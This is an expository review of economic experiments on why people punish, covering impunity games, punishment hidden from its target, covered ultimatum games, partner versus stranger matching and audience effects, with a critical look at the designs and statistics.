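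In the first of Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's online experiments, 1,542 Americans played either an ultimatum game or a private impunity game over 10 cents and stated the smallest offer they would accept. The average was 3.96 cents in the ultimatum game and 3.08 cents in the impunity game, where 32% demanded exactly half. At least 32% of the impunity game players would therefore have refused an 8:2 offer.

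| Experiment | Country | Source of the offers | Impunity decisions per responder | Unfair offers refused under impunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolton and Zwick, as Bolton and colleagues report it | United States | Real proposers | 10 | None in the last five rounds |
| Yamagishi and colleagues | Japan | Preset in two of three studies | Varied by study | 30 to 40% |
| Takagishi and colleagues | Japan | Preset | 10 | About 45% |
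| Ma and colleagues, nobody informed | China | Preset | 1 | 31% |
| Kritikos and Tan, proposer informed | Germany | Real proposers | 1 | 6 of 7 offers up to 10%, none above |
| Buskens and colleagues | Netherlands | Real proposers | 24 | 6.5% |
| Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, first experiment | United States | Real proposers | 1 stated minimum | At least 32% would refuse 8:2 |

Yamagishi and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Bolton and Zwick's to wording. Bolton and Zwick's players chose between boxes that listed payoffs, without the words "accept" and "reject". Choosing a box may feel less like giving in, which would matter to someone protecting their identity. But Buskens and colleagues deliberately used "accept" and "reject" and still found few refusals, so wording can't be the main reason.

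The strategy method doesn't explain the conflict either. Only one of Yamagishi's three studies used it, and the rejection rates were similar in all three. People also tend to punish less under this method, so it should have lowered the rates.

Preset offers are harder to rule out as an explanation, because the experiments that used them took place in Japan and China, while the ones with the fewest refusals used real proposers in Europe and the United States. These comparisons therefore can't separate the effect of preset offers from that of culture. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's participants were Americans playing with real partners, and many demanded half in private, so neither preset offers nor an East Asian sample is necessary for a high refusal rate.

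Their stakes were tiny, however, and it's easy to refuse on principle when doing so costs 2 cents. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara point to a meta-analysis that found no effect of stakes in ultimatum games, but stakes could matter more in impunity games, where a refusal achieves less. Small stakes alone aren't enough to produce refusals, since Bolton and Zwick's responders accepted even 20 cents.

Expectations probably explain part of the conflict. In *Expectations matter in bottom-line setting*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that changing the offers responders expect changes the minimum they will accept in an ultimatum game. Responders in Bolton and Zwick's impunity game had good reason to expect the unequal split. Responders in the Utrecht experiment had the same reason to expect unfair offers in both games, so expectations can't account for the difference between the rates of 33.3% and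 6.5%. But expectations could explain why both rates are lower than Yamagishi's, since people who keep seeing 80:20 offers may get used to them.

The offers in Utrecht may also have been less insulting, because a proposer who offered 80:20 there risked ending up with nothing. In an ordinary impunity game, the proposer knows that the responder is powerless and takes advantage of it.

The most promising explanation is that responders in Utrecht made many decisions and played both games. Refusing every unfair offer in the impunity games would have meant giving up about ten small sums, rather than the one that someone gives up by refusing a single offer out of pride. Switching games every 12 rounds also made it obvious that refusing achieved nothing in the impunity game. Brain responses to unfair offers were weaker in that game, and Buskens and colleagues suggest that responders had already decided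 to accept any offer. Repetition alone isn't a sufficient explanation, because Takagishi's students refused often over ten rounds, although they knew that only two of the rounds would count for payment.

Part of the conflict may come from counting offers instead of people. Four responders in each of the ten sessions in Utrecht wore electrodes. This group accepted the great majority of unfair offers in the impunity game, but its 24 refusals came from eight people, so about a fifth of the group refused at least once. A better test would give each responder one decision in one game, keep the proposers uninformed as in Utrecht, and use the same sums in Japan and the Netherlands.

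### What a refusal under impunity proves

Some private refusals are mistakes. The students in Hefei also filled in an unpaid questionnaire about all nine possible splits. In the most private condition, 36% refused the 8:2 split and 8% refused an equal split. Since an equal split insults nobody, the 8% is a rough estimate of how many answers came from confusion or carelessness. More surprisingly, 26% refused a split that gave them 9 yuan and the proposer 1. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't explain this, because with β below 1, accepting is always worth more than 1 unit and refusing is worth nothing or less. Some students may have been embarrassed to take so much, or may have thought that the proposer would get the money.

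Proposers misjudge these games too. Greiner's *Bounded Rationality in Bargaining Games* replicated and varied Bolton and Zwick's impunity game, and found that proposers acted as if many responders would refuse an equal split, when almost none did. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara excluded anyone who failed comprehension questions. But a participant who understands the payoffs may still treat the question about the smallest acceptable offer as an opening bid, and name a high figure in the hope of getting more.

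Other refusals are directed at the experimenter. In Hefei, when the proposer wouldn't learn of a refusal, the refusal rate was 27 percentage points higher with an experimenter in the cubicle than without one. Experimenters who can link choices to people should therefore be wary of calling a refusal private. Being observed doesn't always change behavior, since Bolton and colleagues found no sign that it made people more generous in dictator games.

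People may also refuse because they think it's the right thing to do. In Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's second experiment, some participants read the instruction "please decide according to what you think is morally right". In the private impunity game, this raised the average minimum acceptable offer from 3.39 to 4.23 pence out of 10, and the share who demanded half from 37% to 56%. It had no clear effect in the ultimatum game. People who state a minimum in advance have little reason to be angry yet, so this fits the identity account better than the commitment account. But the participants may just have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

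In the first experiment, participants who cared more about loyalty, authority and purity demanded more in the impunity game, while those who cared more about fairness and preventing harm demanded less. Perhaps those who demanded less saw no point in a refusal that would help nobody.

If a responder understands the rules, believes that the proposer is real and that nobody will find out about a refusal, and still refuses real money, they aren't trying to punish the proposer, level the payoffs or send a message. They may be angry or protecting their self-respect, but we can't tell which from the refusal alone. We also can't tell from it why other people refuse in the ultimatum game but accept in an impunity game. Those people may want the proposer to lose money or to notice the loss, and an impunity game makes both impossible.

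## Hiding the punishment from its target

As in a private impunity game, the target of hidden punishment does not learn what the punisher did, but here the target loses money. This rules out deterrence and communication as motives, and leaves retribution, inequity aversion and private expression.

### How to lower a payoff in secret

A target who knows what they should have earned will notice that money is missing. The simplest way to prevent this is to withhold the results until the session ends. In Abbink and colleagues' covered version of the ultimatum game, a proposer who made an unequal offer saw a question mark on the screen instead of the result. Proposers learned their total earnings after the eighth and last round.

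This delays the news of a rejection but doesn't suppress it. Proposers earned 5 points from an equal offer, 8 from an unequal offer that the responder accepted, and nothing from one that the responder rejected. Suppose a proposer made four offers of each kind and ended with 36 points. The equal offers brought in 20, so the unequal ones brought in 16, and two responders must have accepted and two rejected. The proposer can't tell which two, but a proposer who had made only one unequal offer could work out when the rejection came.

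Delayed disclosure rules out fewer motives than permanent concealment. It stops a punishment from affecting play during the session, but the punisher can still hope that the target will treat people better the next day, or look forward to the target discovering the punishment when adding up the points. Both motives depend on the target eventually finding out.

Random losses can hide a punishment for longer, though not reliably. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008), 40 students at Tilburg University played in fixed pairs for eight or ten rounds. In each round they earned money by rating magazine advertisements, and could then destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's earnings at no cost to themselves. In the hidden version, the partner also lost a random amount between zero and €1.60, in steps of 10 cents, and saw only the total loss.

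Any loss above €1.60 exposed the destroyer. The random loss was equally likely to be any of 17 amounts, so a student who destroyed the full 80 cents had an 8 in 17 (47%) chance of exposure, while one who destroyed only 10 cents had a 1 in 17 chance. To reduce the 47% to below 5%, the random losses would have to range up to about €16, several times what the students earned in a round.

The experiment also shows that secrecy can increase harm. The students started with no grievance against their partners, yet they destroyed money in 39.4% of decisions in the hidden version, compared with 8.5% in the open version, where victims retaliated at once. If a target can retaliate, hiding the punishment encourages it by removing the fear of revenge but discourages it by removing the hope of deterrence, so the two effects may cancel out.

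### Rejections that proposers couldn't see

Abbink's ultimatum game avoids the problem of revenge because proposers could not retaliate. The 192 participants were students in Bonn and Jerusalem. Each session had eight proposers and eight responders, and every proposer met every responder once over eight rounds. Proposers chose between an equal split (5:5) and an unequal one (8:2), and responders could reject only the unequal one. In six sessions proposers saw each response immediately, and in the other six they saw a question mark instead.

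Responders rejected an average of 22.5% of unequal offers in the covered sessions and 40.6% in the open ones. The difference has a one-tailed p-value of 0.09, and a test for a difference in either direction would double that. Rejection rates in the open sessions ranged from 10 to 80%. The session with 80% had only 15 unequal offers, about a third as many as most of the others, but it has the same weight in the average. Pooling all the unequal offers in the raw data that Abbink and colleagues published gives 23% and 35%, a gap of about 12 percentage points instead of 18.

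The gap in rejection rates between the open and covered sessions had nearly closed by the final round. The rate fell from 39.8% in the first four rounds to 29.1% in the last four in the open sessions, and from 24.2% to 21.4% in the covered sessions. In the final round, responders rejected 7 of 29 unequal offers in the open sessions and 6 of 27 in the covered ones. Abbink and colleagues concluded that responders made the extra rejections in earlier rounds to educate proposers for the benefit of other responders, since that motive weakens as fewer rounds remain.

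The final round is weak evidence for this. With so few offers, the margin of error on the difference is about 22 points either way, so a steady gap of 12 points would also fit the figures. The fall during the open sessions is better evidence, but Abbink and colleagues thought of the main rival explanation only after they had the data. An earlier draft, Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir's *The Covered Response Ultimatum Game* (1999), reports the same rejection rates but does not mention that responders might simply enjoy punishing openly, which seminar participants suggested later.

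The covered rejections are easier to interpret because responders could not have hoped to change anyone's play in the session, yet they gave up 2 points in more than a fifth of cases. But rejecting an 8:2 offer also removes a 6-point gap, so inequity aversion explains these rejections as well as retribution does.

### Could the open rejections have paid off?

Deterrence works only if proposers respond to it. In the open sessions, proposers followed 35 of 79 rejections with an equal offer, or 44.3%. They did so after 16 of 140 acceptances, or 11.4%. An equal offer gives the next responder 5 points where an unequal one gives 2, so a rejection that cost one responder 2 points was worth about

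(0.443 − 0.114) × 3 ≈ 1 point

to the next responder who met that proposer.

The effect would have to last at full strength for two rounds to repay the cost, and it probably didn't. Proposers went back to the unequal offer after 46% of their equal ones. If all later responders accept, a proposer makes an equal offer with probability 0.54 after an equal offer and 0.114 after an unequal one, so each round keeps 0.54 − 0.114, or about 43%, of the previous round's effect. The gains to later responders are roughly 0.99, 0.42, 0.18 and so on, for a total of 1.7 points. By this estimate, responders as a group lost slightly from each rejection, and the responder who rejected the offer never met that proposer again. Responders may still have rejected offers in the hope of educating proposers, because that motive only requires them to expect rejection to work.

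Responders can earn more by rejecting unequal offers if enough of them do so. If they reject a fraction r of unequal offers, such an offer earns the proposer 8 × (1 − r) points on average, which is less than the 5 points from an equal offer when r exceeds 3/8. Abbink and colleagues found that responders tended to earn least in sessions with rejection rates near 3/8 and more in sessions with very low or very high rates, though twelve sessions are too few to be sure.

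The estimate of how proposers responded is only a correlation, since nobody assigned the rejections at random. For example, rejections were more common in early rounds, when proposers may have been trying out both offers anyway. Differences between sessions probably don't explain all of the correlation, because proposers switched more often after rejections in all six sessions. An experimenter could measure the causal effect by showing proposers a random half of the responses and comparing what they do after rejections they saw with what they do after rejections they didn't see.

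### Late disclosure in public goods games

Fudenberg and Pathak (2010), in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, compared observed and unobserved punishment among 132 students from universities in the Boston area. The students played Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, but with fines at a ratio of 1:3. In the observed sessions, they saw their losses from punishment after each period. In the unobserved sessions, they learned their total losses only after ten periods, and never learned who had punished them or when. Five of the six sessions continued with a second set of ten periods.

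The computer reshuffled the groups after every period, but players could still meet again. In a session of 24 people, each player had a 3 in 23 chance of being grouped with a given person in the next period. Over nine further periods, someone who punished a free rider in the first could expect to meet them about once more. In the observed sessions, where targets saw the punishment, a punisher could therefore hope to benefit slightly and to help the target's other future partners. If such hopes drove punishment, players should have punished less when the target didn't know about it.

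Players punished slightly more in the unobserved sessions. In an average period, the share who punished someone was about 13 percentage points higher. Players also contributed more, giving 60 to 65% of their tokens compared with 35 to 45%.

These increases may be due to chance, because there were only two observed sessions, with 44 players in total. One of them took place on the same day as an unobserved session, and contributions were similarly low in both. The statistical tests also treat players' choices as independent, although people in the same session influence one another. It's safer to conclude that hiding the punishment didn't noticeably reduce it.

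A player who expected a second set of periods might have hoped that news of the punishment after the first set would improve behavior in the second. But nothing followed the second set, and in an average period of that set, between 26 and 36% of players in the unobserved sessions still punished someone.

Fudenberg and Pathak suggest that people contributed so much, without feeling any punishment along the way, because they expected free riders to be punished. That expectation would have been correct. A player who contributes 10 tokens less than the rest of the group keeps those 10 but, at 0.4 tokens for each, gets 4 fewer from the project, a gain of 6. In the unobserved sessions such a player received about 2.2 extra punishment points, which took away 6.6 tokens. Free riders therefore ended up slightly worse off, although nobody could see this until the end. In the observed sessions the same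 behavior attracted only about one extra point, which took away 3 tokens, so free riders still came out about 3 tokens ahead.

Funaki, Takeuchi and Vyrastekova (2011), in *Sanctioning as a social norm*, also found similar amounts of punishment whether targets learned of it at once or only at the end of the experiment. In both cases players adjusted their contributions to avoid being the free rider, which they didn't do when punishment was impossible, so expecting a fine was apparently enough to change their behavior.

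Deterrence should be more valuable when groups stay together, because the punisher is sure to meet the target again. In *The joint benefits of observed and unobserved social sanctions*, Glöckner, Kube and Nicklisch (2014) had 92 people, mostly students in Bonn, play ten periods in fixed groups of four. Players assigned an average of 1.29 punishment points when targets learned of the punishment immediately, and 1.51 when targets learned of it after the last period. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.61).

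Deterrence may still have played a part. Players in fixed groups may also fear revenge, as Fudenberg and Pathak point out. Glöckner and colleagues changed the players' labels every period, but a free rider who lost money could still suspect the high contributors. Delaying news of the punishment removed the danger of revenge, which may have offset the loss of deterrence as a motive.

In a third version of their game, players could choose between immediate and delayed points at the same price, and assigned 0.40 immediate points and 0.28 delayed ones. Someone interested only in better behavior during the game would never buy a delayed point, because an immediate one takes away just as much and might also change what the target does. Yet about 40% of the points were delayed. The buyers may have wanted to take money from the target without risking revenge.

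Players often gave someone immediate punishment points in one period and delayed points in the next, which Glöckner and colleagues interpret as a warning followed by a penalty. Groups with both options cooperated best. They earned 28.1 tokens per period, compared with 23.3 in groups with only immediate punishment and 21.8 in groups with only delayed punishment.

### Fines that the target never discovers

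In all of these public goods games, the target eventually learned of the punishment. Crockett and colleagues concealed it permanently in a trust game with three players. A punisher and a bystander each start with 5 Swiss francs, which they can entrust to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies each entrusted sum by a whole number between 2 and 6. The trustee chooses to return 0, 25 or 50% of one player's multiplied sum, and a computer sets how much the other player gets back. The punisher then receives another 5 francs and can spend any part of it to take twice that amount from the trustee.

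The punisher is the victim if the trustee chose how much to return to him, and a third party if the trustee chose the bystander's return. Both kinds of game have three players, so the size of the audience can't explain a difference between them. In control games, the computer chose both returns, so the trustee was responsible for neither.

The 111 punishers, all men, each made decisions in 54 games with different partners. Some games allowed open punishment and others hidden punishment. The researchers had collected the bystanders' and trustees' decisions in advance, so they could give every punisher the same 54 games without deceiving anyone. One game, chosen at random, counted for payment.

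Trustees got their money by post. If the punishment was open, they also learned by letter whether the punisher had fined them and by how much. If it was hidden, they got no such letter, and they couldn't work out the fine from the payment because they didn't know how much they had originally received or how much the computer had returned.

Suppose that a trustee returned nothing to the punisher and ends up with 30 francs. The multiplier may have been 3, which turned the two entrusted sums into 15 francs each, and the computer may have returned nothing to the bystander. Or the multiplier may have been 4, which gave the trustee 40 francs, and either the computer returned 10 or it returned nothing and the punisher took 10. The trustee cannot tell from the payment which of these happened. An experimenter who copies this method also has to check that fines don't produce distinctive amounts, because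 a payment of 29.80 francs would reveal the fine if unpunished trustees only ever received round sums.

### Isolating retribution

Experimenters can compare two hidden games in which all three players have the same payoffs before any punishment. The trustee chose to return nothing to the punisher in one game, and the computer made that choice in the other. Secrecy removes deterrence and the communicative motive from both games, and someone who dislikes being behind or enjoys doing harm has the same reason to pay in both. The trustee has done something wrong only in the first game, so extra spending there points to retribution. Some of it could be private expression, since a person who has been cheated may pay to act out anger that bad luck wouldn't provoke.

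Crockett and colleagues report their results as Cohen's d, a standardized measure of the size of an effect. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. These are the effects on the amount that punishers spent:

| Effect on spending | Punisher is the victim | Punisher is a third party |
|---|---|---|
| How much the trustee returned, open punishment | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| How much the trustee returned, hidden punishment | 0.74 | 0.47 |
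| How much more the size of the return mattered if the trustee chose it, hidden punishment | 0.61 | 0.51 |

The first two rows show that punishers treated stingy and generous trustees differently even when the trustee would never know. The evidence is weakest for third parties who punished in secret. The effect on how much they spent just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052), but the effect on whether they punished at all was clearer (p = 0.017). In the last row, which contains the test of retribution, punishers spent more on secretly punishing trustees who had chosen to return nothing than on punishing those for whom the computer had made that choice.

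This difference was larger for victims than for third parties. Victims spent more than third parties on hidden punishment when the trustee had chosen to return nothing (d = 0.52), but the two groups didn't differ significantly when the computer had made the choice. Being personally harmed therefore seems to strengthen the retributive motive in particular.

Victims also punished stingy trustees more often and more heavily in the open than in secret. They may have wanted to deter the trustees or to be heard. The extra spending on open punishment was no larger for victims than for third parties. A few punishers fined trustees who had returned half. Secrecy made no difference to these fines, so they look more like spite than an attempt to teach anyone a lesson.

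The fee-fine ratio creates one weakness in the contrast. At 1:2, each franc the punisher spends reduces a richer trustee's lead by one franc, so by Fehr and Schmidt's formula for two players a person needs an α above 1 to pay for equality alone. Someone with an α of 0.8 towards a lucky trustee and 1.2 towards a greedy one would punish only the greedy trustee, and would look like a retributive punisher in this experiment. Repeating the hidden games at 1:1 would settle the matter, because no fine could then reduce the trustee's lead. The effect sizes also don't measure how many francs people will pay for retribution, only how large the differences were relative to the variation in the data.

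*Children punish third parties to satisfy both consequentialist and retributive motives* reports similar results from two studies in which 251 children, aged between about five and seven, could give something up to punish a transgressor. The children's choices showed that they wanted both to teach the transgressor a lesson and to give them what they deserved.

### Hiding the effect from the punisher

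An experimenter can also let the target know about the punishment and vary what the punisher learns afterwards. Funk and Mischkowski's *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* describes such a one-shot public goods game, with groups of four and a fee-fine ratio of 1:4. Half of the groups knew they would later see whether the other players regretted their contributions and how much those players would contribute next time, and the rest knew they wouldn't. Funk and Mischkowski reasoned that if people punish to reform others, they should pay more to punish when they can find out whether it worked.

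Among the 203 people who had understood the game, the prospect of learning whether the target reformed had no detectable effect on spending (p = 0.595). This is evidence against a wish to see the target reform, but it provides little evidence about deterrence itself, because a person can want someone to improve without needing to watch it happen. For example, a driver may report a dangerous stranger to the police and never ask what came of it.

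The experiment also produced little punishment. Participants contributed almost three quarters of their money, and about 70% punished nobody. Afterwards, 28 people in the groups without the information wrongly remembered what they had been told, compared with four in the other groups. Funk and Mischkowski suspect that the 28 misread the question, but if those people did expect to see the effects, the two conditions differed less than intended. The promise of information may also have deterred some punishers, because the news could be bad.

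### When concealment fails

Motives depend on what the punisher expects, so a leak matters only if the punisher anticipates it. Abbink's proposers could count their rejections at the end, but this affects the interpretation only if responders realized that proposers could do so. Conversely, even a perfectly hidden fine doesn't rule out deterrence as a motive if the punisher suspects that the target will guess they were fined.

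Crockett and colleagues made punishers pass a quiz on the difference between open and hidden punishment before they began. Passing shows that punishers understood the instructions, but they may still think that a trustee who gets a disappointing payment will guess why. It would help to ask punishers afterwards how likely they thought the target was to find out, and to check whether those who thought it impossible still punished in secret. Showing punishers the exact message that the target will receive should also reduce doubt.

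Playing all 54 games may have influenced the punishers too. Someone who sees "open" and "hidden" alternate dozens of times can tell that the researchers are interested in secrecy, and may think they should respond to it. Assigning each punisher only open or only hidden punishment would avoid this, but it would take many more participants. The researchers also recorded every decision, so the punishment was hidden only from the trustee.

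Crockett and colleagues recruited only men as punishers, which further limits the result. Women made up 62% of the participants in the experiment by Glöckner and colleagues, where people paid for punishment that the target wouldn't discover until the end, so such behavior probably isn't limited to men. But that experiment had neither permanent concealment nor choices made by a computer, so it can't show whether retribution is as strong in women as in the men in Crockett's study.

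## Removing future encounters and observers

An experimenter who wants the target to know about a fine has to remove any later benefit to the punisher by ensuring that the punisher and target never meet again and that nobody whose opinion could matter later is watching.

### Who meets again

How much a punisher can hope to gain depends on the matching scheme, the rule that decides who plays with whom in each round. The table below shows how many more times someone who punishes in the first round can expect to meet the target, assuming a session of 24 people who play in groups of four.

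| Scheme | Expected later meetings | Strategic reason to punish that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed partners, ten rounds | 9 | Better treatment by the target |
| Random strangers, ten rounds | About 1.2 | A weak hope of meeting the target again |
| Strangers who never meet twice | 0 | Improvement that spreads through other players |
| Announced last round | 0 | None within the session |
| Fixed partners, 90% chance of another round each time | 9 | Better treatment by the target, in late rounds as much as in early ones |

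Strangers who never meet twice can still affect one another indirectly. If Ann fines Bob, Bob may treat Carol better, and Carol may then be more generous when she meets Ann. If the experimenter announces the last round, players know that a fine in that round can't benefit them this way.

In theory, an announced end should also weaken deterrence in earlier rounds. If round ten is the last, selfish players won't pay to fine anyone in it, so nobody needs to fear a fine. Fining someone in round nine therefore won't deter them in round ten, and the same reasoning applies back to round one. But this assumes that all players know the others are selfish. A selfish player who thinks others will take a fine as a warning still has a reason to punish early.

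If each round has a probability δ of leading to another, players can always expect δ/(1 − δ) more rounds, which is 9 when δ is 0.9. In a game known to last ten rounds, the number of rounds still to come falls from 9 in the first round to zero in the last. An experimenter can therefore compare groups that start with the same expected number of future rounds, when that number later falls in only some of them. If punishment declines only in the groups with a known end, it was probably partly meant to deter.

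Fehr and Gächter told players when the experiment would end because an earlier experiment by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues had used fixed groups, an unknown number of rounds and reputations that other players could see. Those players had material reasons to punish, so their fines were weak evidence of other motives.

### Partners and strangers

Fehr and Gächter compared partners and strangers among 112 students in Zurich. Forty stayed in the same groups of four for ten periods, and 72 played in sessions of 24 in which the groups changed at random after every period. All played ten periods with the punishment stage and ten without. In the fixed groups, the computer shuffled the order of contributions on screen, so players couldn't follow a particular free rider from one period to the next.

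Partners contributed an average of 17.0 of their 20 tokens with punishment and 7.5 without it, while strangers contributed 11.5 and 3.7. Strangers punished more often, however. In 368 of 720 decisions among strangers (51%), a player contributed less than the full 20 tokens and was punished, compared with 125 of 400 among partners (31%). Partners had less free riding to punish, so their lower rate does not show that future meetings make people less punitive.

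Partners punished the same offence more harshly than strangers did. For each token a player contributed below the others' average, the player received 0.42 extra punishment points among partners and 0.24 among strangers. A player 10 tokens below the average could therefore expect about 4.2 extra points from partners and 2.4 from strangers. Subtracting the second figure from the first would attribute 1.8 points to deterrence, which is probably too much because partners also had a clearer standard to enforce. Among partners, 57% of contributions were within 2 tokens of the others' average, compared with 26% among strangers.

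The incentive to deter differed far more between partners and strangers than the punishment did. After a fine, 89% of low contributors among partners gave more in the next period, and the average increase was 4.6 tokens. Among strangers, 78% gave more, and the average increase was 3.8 tokens. The increase was worth about 1.8 tokens (0.4 × 4.6) to a partner in the next period. A stranger had only a 3 in 23 chance of meeting the same person again, so the expected benefit was about 0.2 tokens. Although some of these players might have given more anyway, the benefit was about nine times as large for partners and their punishment was less than twice as harsh, so most of the punishment among strangers must have had another motive.

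A benefit of 0.2 tokens per period is small, but if the improvement lasted, a 1-token fine in the first period could repay the punisher by the tenth. Fehr and Gächter stress that strangers had almost no chance of meeting all three of the same people again in the next period, but the chance of meeting at least one of them was about 36%.

Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions of 24 people each in which nobody met the same person twice and everyone knew it. Free riders received about as much punishment as they had in the sessions that matched strangers at random. Participants also kept punishing in the sixth and last period, when it could no longer improve anyone's behavior in the game.

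This last-round evidence is slightly weaker because players learned only after the last period that a "new experiment" without punishment would follow. Anyone who had guessed that there was more to come might have punished with that in mind. Surprise restarts also lead participants to distrust an announced end, so it's better to test last-round punishment at the real end of a session.

Last rounds are also hard to compare between groups with different histories. In round ten, partners and strangers faced the same game, because nothing followed it, yet partners contributed an average of 18.2 tokens and strangers 12.3. Any difference in how much they punished could likewise come from the previous nine rounds rather than from the lack of a future. In a cleaner test, all groups would play nine rounds under the same conditions, and then a random half would be told that the tenth is the last and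 the other half that more will follow. The main sign so far that some punishment declines as fewer rounds remain is Abbink's ultimatum experiment, where the gap between open and covered rejections nearly closed by the last round.

Removing later meetings also removes the fear of revenge, as delaying news of a fine does, so comparing partners with strangers may understate how much partners want to deter. When Nikiforakis let players punish those who had punished them, contributions declined steadily among both partners and strangers, about as fast as they did without any punishment.

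### When others have already punished

A fine that reforms a free rider benefits the whole group, whoever pays for it, so economists call punishment a second-order public good, one that helps maintain another public good. Suppose a free rider in Fehr and Gächter's game gains 6 tokens by holding back 10. If two members have already taken 8 tokens from him, free riding is unprofitable, and a third member who only wants to deter him can save the fee. A member who enjoys punishing gets no pleasure from the others' fines and has as much reason to pay as before.

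In *Peer punishment in teams* (2012), Casari and Luini tested whether people in small teams working on a cooperative task punished each other for deterrence. If team members punished for the good of the group, they should have held back when others had already punished the target. Instead, they ignored that one member's punishment could substitute for another's. Casari and Luini concluded that people have a taste for punishing. In a 2006 draft of the paper, they had made the stronger claim that people value the satisfaction of retaliating, not the deterrence.

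The result also counts against some motives other than deterrence. Someone who wants a cheat to lose what he deserves should stop punishing once others have taken that much from him, and someone who wants equal payoffs should stop once the others' fines have closed the gap. People who ignore the others' fines seem to want to do the punishing themselves, which fits private expression or a wish to deliver their own message better than it fits a concern for what the target ends up with.

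However, Casari and Luini wrote in the draft that people chose with little strategic reasoning. Some may have wanted to deter the free rider without noticing that others had already punished enough to do so. An experimenter could check this by showing each punisher how much the target had lost so far and whether free riding was still profitable. If people kept punishing with this information, oversight would be a less likely explanation. Casari and Luini also call the taste "hard-wired", but an experiment with adults can't show whether they were born with it or learned it.

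### What punishers tell their teammates

Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, used team chats to observe how people discuss their decisions as they make them. They recruited 336 students at the University of York for a public goods game with fixed groups over 15 periods. In some sessions each of the four players in a group was an individual, and in others each was a team of three people who earned the same amount. Before every decision, teammates had one minute to chat on the computer. Each then submitted a choice, and the median became the team's decision.

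Half of the sessions allowed punishment and then counter-punishment, both at a fee-fine ratio of 1:3. The evidence on motives for punishment comes from the 120 students who played in teams in these sessions. Two people independently sorted the students' messages by motive, and Kamei and Tabero used only the categories on which the two agreed reasonably well.

Teams punished more when they talked about a target's low contribution or gave an emotional reason, such as anger or the enjoyment of punishing. They punished less when they were content with how things were going. Emotional reasons also predicted counter-punishment. None of the categories that predicted punishment concerned changing the target's later behavior, although the groups stayed together and deterrence was possible.

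Some teams considered later behavior when they decided how much to contribute. They proposed a high contribution to encourage others to cooperate, and such proposals predicted higher contributions. If the same people had also had strategic reasons for punishing, they would probably have mentioned them when discussing punishment.

Still, the chats don't show what the teams would have done if the game had been about to end. An angry team may also expect its fine to deter the target and see no need to say so. If teams expressed a wish to deter in so many ways that the coders disagreed about how to classify it, that category would have dropped out of the analysis. The computer also gave the teams new identifying letters each period, which made it harder to follow up a warning to a particular target. It would help to compare chats in the last period with those in earlier ones, and to run the same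 game with strangers.

Counter-punishment shows that the motive for punishing can be very different from its effect. Teams and individuals retaliated about as severely against people who had punished free riding as against people who had punished generosity. This retaliation discourages the punishment of free riding. Contributions were only slightly higher when punishment was possible, and the difference could be due to chance.

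### Punishing in front of others

Punishers can also benefit later if others are watching, which creates two strategic motives. A third party who fines a cheat may seem dangerous to cross, which can deter others (general deterrence), or trustworthy, which can attract partners without deterring anyone.

In *Audience effects on moralistic punishment* (2007), Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien tested whether third parties punish more when others will know about it. In their second experiment, 87 students at the University of Pennsylvania each had $10 and saw the record of a prisoner's dilemma from an earlier session. The first player had cooperated and the second had then defected, so the second got $30 and the first got nothing. If both had cooperated, each would have received $25. The students could pay to reduce the defector's earnings, and each dollar they spent removed three.

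In the anonymous condition, participants who could punish a defector sealed the money in envelopes and dropped the defector's deduction into a bin outside the room. In another condition, participants knew they would have to count out the amount in front of an experimenter. In a third, they also had to stand up and announce it to everyone in the session, which had 14 or 16 participants.

| Who would know | Share who punished | Average spent |
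|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 42% | $1.06 |
| The experimenter | 65% | $2.54 |
| The experimenters and other participants | 67% | $3.17 |

The defector had gained $5 by defecting. The average anonymous fine was $3.18, so the defector still came out ahead, but the average fine with the experimenter watching was $7.62. The larger audience made no clear further difference. Kurzban and colleagues' first experiment, which used a trust game, gave less clear evidence of the same effect. In that experiment, 38% punished anonymously and 47% punished when the experimenter would know.

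One student in the anonymous condition wrote that there was "no reason not to take as much money as I could", but still felt obliged to deduct a little. In the public condition, at least one participant lied when announcing the outcome, presumably to make a better impression.

It is less clear that the students expected to gain anything from their audience, since they had little reason to think they would meet those people again. None wrote that they had punished because others were watching, though they may have been unaware of this motive or unwilling to admit it. Independent raters also judged the explanations of observed students to be angrier, so an audience may make people angrier rather than more calculating.

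Kurzban and colleagues suggest that an audience matters less to victims than to third parties, citing Bolton and Zwick's finding that hiding responders' choices from the experimenter had little effect on their refusals. But in an experiment in Hefei, where a refusal cost the proposer nothing, students refused unfair offers made to them much more often when someone would know. An audience may matter less to victims when they can hurt the person who wronged them.

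### Habits from a world of repeated meetings

The main objection to all these designs is that people may bring habits into the laboratory from everyday life, where they usually meet again. Suppose that punishing someone costs 2 units and brings a benefit of 10 if the two meet again. Punishing then yields a net gain on average if the chance of another meeting is above 20%. In a small community the chance is nearly always higher, so a person who punishes without estimating it will do well. That person loses 2 units in the rare one-shot encounter, while someone who wrongly assumes that an encounter is one-shot misses a net gain of 8.

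Delton, Krasnow and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to generosity in 2011. Jordan and Rand argued in 2020 that people also habitually act as if their reputation were at stake, which could make them punish when nobody is watching.

Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, extended the argument to third parties. In a small community, someone who mistreats your neighbor may mistreat you next, so punishing them early can benefit you. Krasnow and colleagues proposed that third-party punishment comes from a psychology that evolved to protect oneself and people one values, and that this psychology still operates in anonymous games.

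In the first study, 120 people played a third-party punishment game. They also chose between money for themselves and money for another player, which measured how much they valued that player. Dictators who gave the recipient less also valued the punisher less (r = 0.43). Punishers expected this, and the less they thought the dictator valued them, the more they punished.

The second study, with 400 people online, separated how dictators treated the punisher from how they treated someone else. Dictators gave either 10 or 50 cents out of a dollar. When punishers knew only how the dictator had treated other people, they punished poor treatment of those people. When they also knew how the dictator had treated them, that treatment clearly affected how much they punished. The effect of how the dictator had treated the other person was about a seventh as large and was not statistically significant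 (p = 0.106). Krasnow and colleagues argue that people who wanted to advertise their fairness should have punished the mistreatment of someone else even when the dictator had treated them well.

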